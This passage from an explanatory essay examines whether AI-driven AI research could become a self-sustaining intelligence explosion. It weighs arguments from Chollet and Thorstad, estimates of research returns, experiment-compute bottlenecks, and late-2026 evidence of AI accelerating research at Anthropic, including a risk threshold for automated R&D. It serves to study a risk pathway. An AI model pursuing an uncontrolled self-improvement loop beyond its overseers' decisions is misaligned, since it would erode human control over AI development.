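François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence can't be separated from its surroundings. A human brain relies on language, books, tools and other people for what it achieves. No single brain has ever designed a mind better than itself, and improvements come from civilisation as a whole. A better brain would therefore soon be limited by its surroundings.

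This is a good argument against a lone genius machine, but it is weaker against large numbers of AI researchers, who would have the same libraries and tools as people and could build on one another's results. They would still have to wait for experiments. That is a real constraint, but it comes from what research requires and doesn't show that machines can't do it.

Chollet also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system. Its results produce better instruments and better-trained scientists, and the resources going into it have grown exponentially, yet in his judgement it advances at a roughly constant rate. If capability grew at a constant rate while total research grew exponentially, capability would grow as the logarithm of *R*, and *r* would fall towards zero, so Good's argument would fail.

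The answer depends on how capability is measured, and the model needs it measured by how fast a system does research, not by how important its discoveries seem. Cunningham and colleagues give a measure that is closer to this. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5 times a year, so progress wasn't linear. But it took a lot of extra effort, and whether *r* is above 1 depends on how much.

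In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical limits eventually apply, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in ability. He also thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs more evidence than its supporters have supplied.

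Ideas do get harder to find, but *r* already allows for that. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping chips improving at their usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is often cited as a case of severely diminishing returns. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, or about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers. If transistors had done the research, in proportion to their number, *r* would have been about 5. Humans did the research, so the example shows only that research can become 18 times harder in a field where a closed loop would still speed up.

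Physical limits alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because it could go a long way before reaching them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer.

### Estimating *r* for software

Economists estimate *r* from periods when people were doing the research. If effort and results both grow at steady rates, then

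*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Research effort combines staff and the computing they use, each weighted by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures, many of them from the research organisation Epoch AI. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

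If we assume that staff grows 2.5-fold a year and give staff growth a weight of one third, research effort grows about threefold a year. The table shows what this rough calculation implies for different estimates of algorithmic progress.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
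| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

So *r* could be above or below 1. Most of the range comes from disagreement over how fast algorithms have improved, and companies have published little about the computing that went into models since 2024. The effort figures are also uncertain, because not all staff do research and nobody outside the companies knows how much computing they use to run AI models as researchers.

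Published estimates of *r* vary about as widely. In a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI studied older kinds of software. They estimated a value a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records but is very different from a language model.

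These figures may also be too high for a loop running on a fixed number of chips. The table's first two rows come from a study that found faster algorithmic progress at larger scales. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore come from having bigger computers each year, and that part would fade if the computers stopped growing.

### Do experiments hold up the loop?

A high *r* is not enough if more capable AI adds little to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: *r*, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to be *self-sustaining*, meaning that it needs no growth in staff or chips. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, as it does in the simple model with *r* = 2.

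People disagree most about the second quantity. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing, and an AI that thinks a thousand times faster will still have to wait for the results. One estimate is that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its development computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

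labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computing⁰·⁴⁵.

With ten times the labour and the same computing, progress is 3.5 times as fast. If labour and capability grow at the same rate as efficiency, the loop's strength is then only 0.55 × *r*, so *r* would have to exceed 1.8 instead of 1. Only the highest estimate in the table above does. The formula may still overstate the speedup. If research needs labour and computing in fixed proportions, ten times the labour with the same computing doesn't speed up progress at all.

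On the other hand, a better researcher wastes fewer experiments and can learn more from small ones. More efficient training also lets the same chips run more tests of a given size, although it doesn't reduce the computing needed for tests on the largest models if companies keep making those models larger. Most of the argument depends on how far labour can replace computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 using changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive.

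Companies can also buy more chips as their models earn more money. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop that runs through the economy and back into computing and data. It can keep progress accelerating when algorithms alone would not, but it should be slower because building factories and power stations and finding customers takes time.

Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 1 unit of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use to a tenth reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, and cutting it to zero reduces the total to 1. The loop could look explosive while that process was improving and then stall, with a total gain of at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, but some of that work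 has limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast on that chip.

They also estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Based on engineers' reports about working with AI, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, or about 60 per cent of what is needed. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope and say that the gain per point has been rising.

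### Evidence from AI research in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tracked the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original results as four months, and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially now that METR has added much longer tasks. These results show that the base learner is improving, but they aren't evidence of a closed loop, because staff and computing grew as well, and we would expect steadily growing inputs to produce a steady doubling even if AI had contributed nothing.

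The same tests included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is part of the improver's job, so weak judgement is a possible bottleneck of the kind Thorstad has in mind. Coding benchmark scores can also overstate usefulness. METR's research *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

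AI can also do research on other AI without closing a loop. Suppose a company has agents look for ways to make small models more honest. The agents are the improver at level 1, and the small models are the base learners. If nothing the agents find is used to improve the agents, the loop stays open, however good their methods are.

AI companies use at least some of their models' output to build better models. Anthropic, for example, uses its Claude models to help develop the next ones, and Chen and colleagues cite its statement that Claude was writing over 80 per cent of its merged code by May 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by September, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds that work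 up.

The amount of code doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But coding may have become enormously faster while most of the extra code is worth little, or moderately faster while extra code is still valuable.

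The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on models, staff and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which summarises the results, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

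The figure of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, the result surprised people who had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

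If the factor of two is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing. If each had supplied half of past progress, and computing kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the estimate to about 10 times, while Anthropic's staff informally report 12.

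Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments, as distinct from final training runs. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 7.4 times the labour if experimental computing stays on its old path, but only 4.2 times if there is twice as much of it. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters for *r* because extra chips that a company buys because its AI is useful belong to the slower economic loop, and a loop running on fixed hardware would not have them.

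The assessment is evidence of a better improver and a partly closed loop. People and models now make up the improver together, and the new models they produce become part of it. People still choose most of the directions, and Chen and colleagues found few fully closed loops in the published research. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

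A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration. Handing a large share of the work to AI would speed up research once even if *r* were 0.5. After that, as Cotra points out, each further advance takes more work, so AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She thinks it could grow much faster than that, because better models speed up the research that produces better models, and a simple extrapolation would then bring superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the same period. But the extrapolation assumes that the returns hold up, and in its first year a loop with an *r* just below 1 would look much like one with an *r* just above 1.
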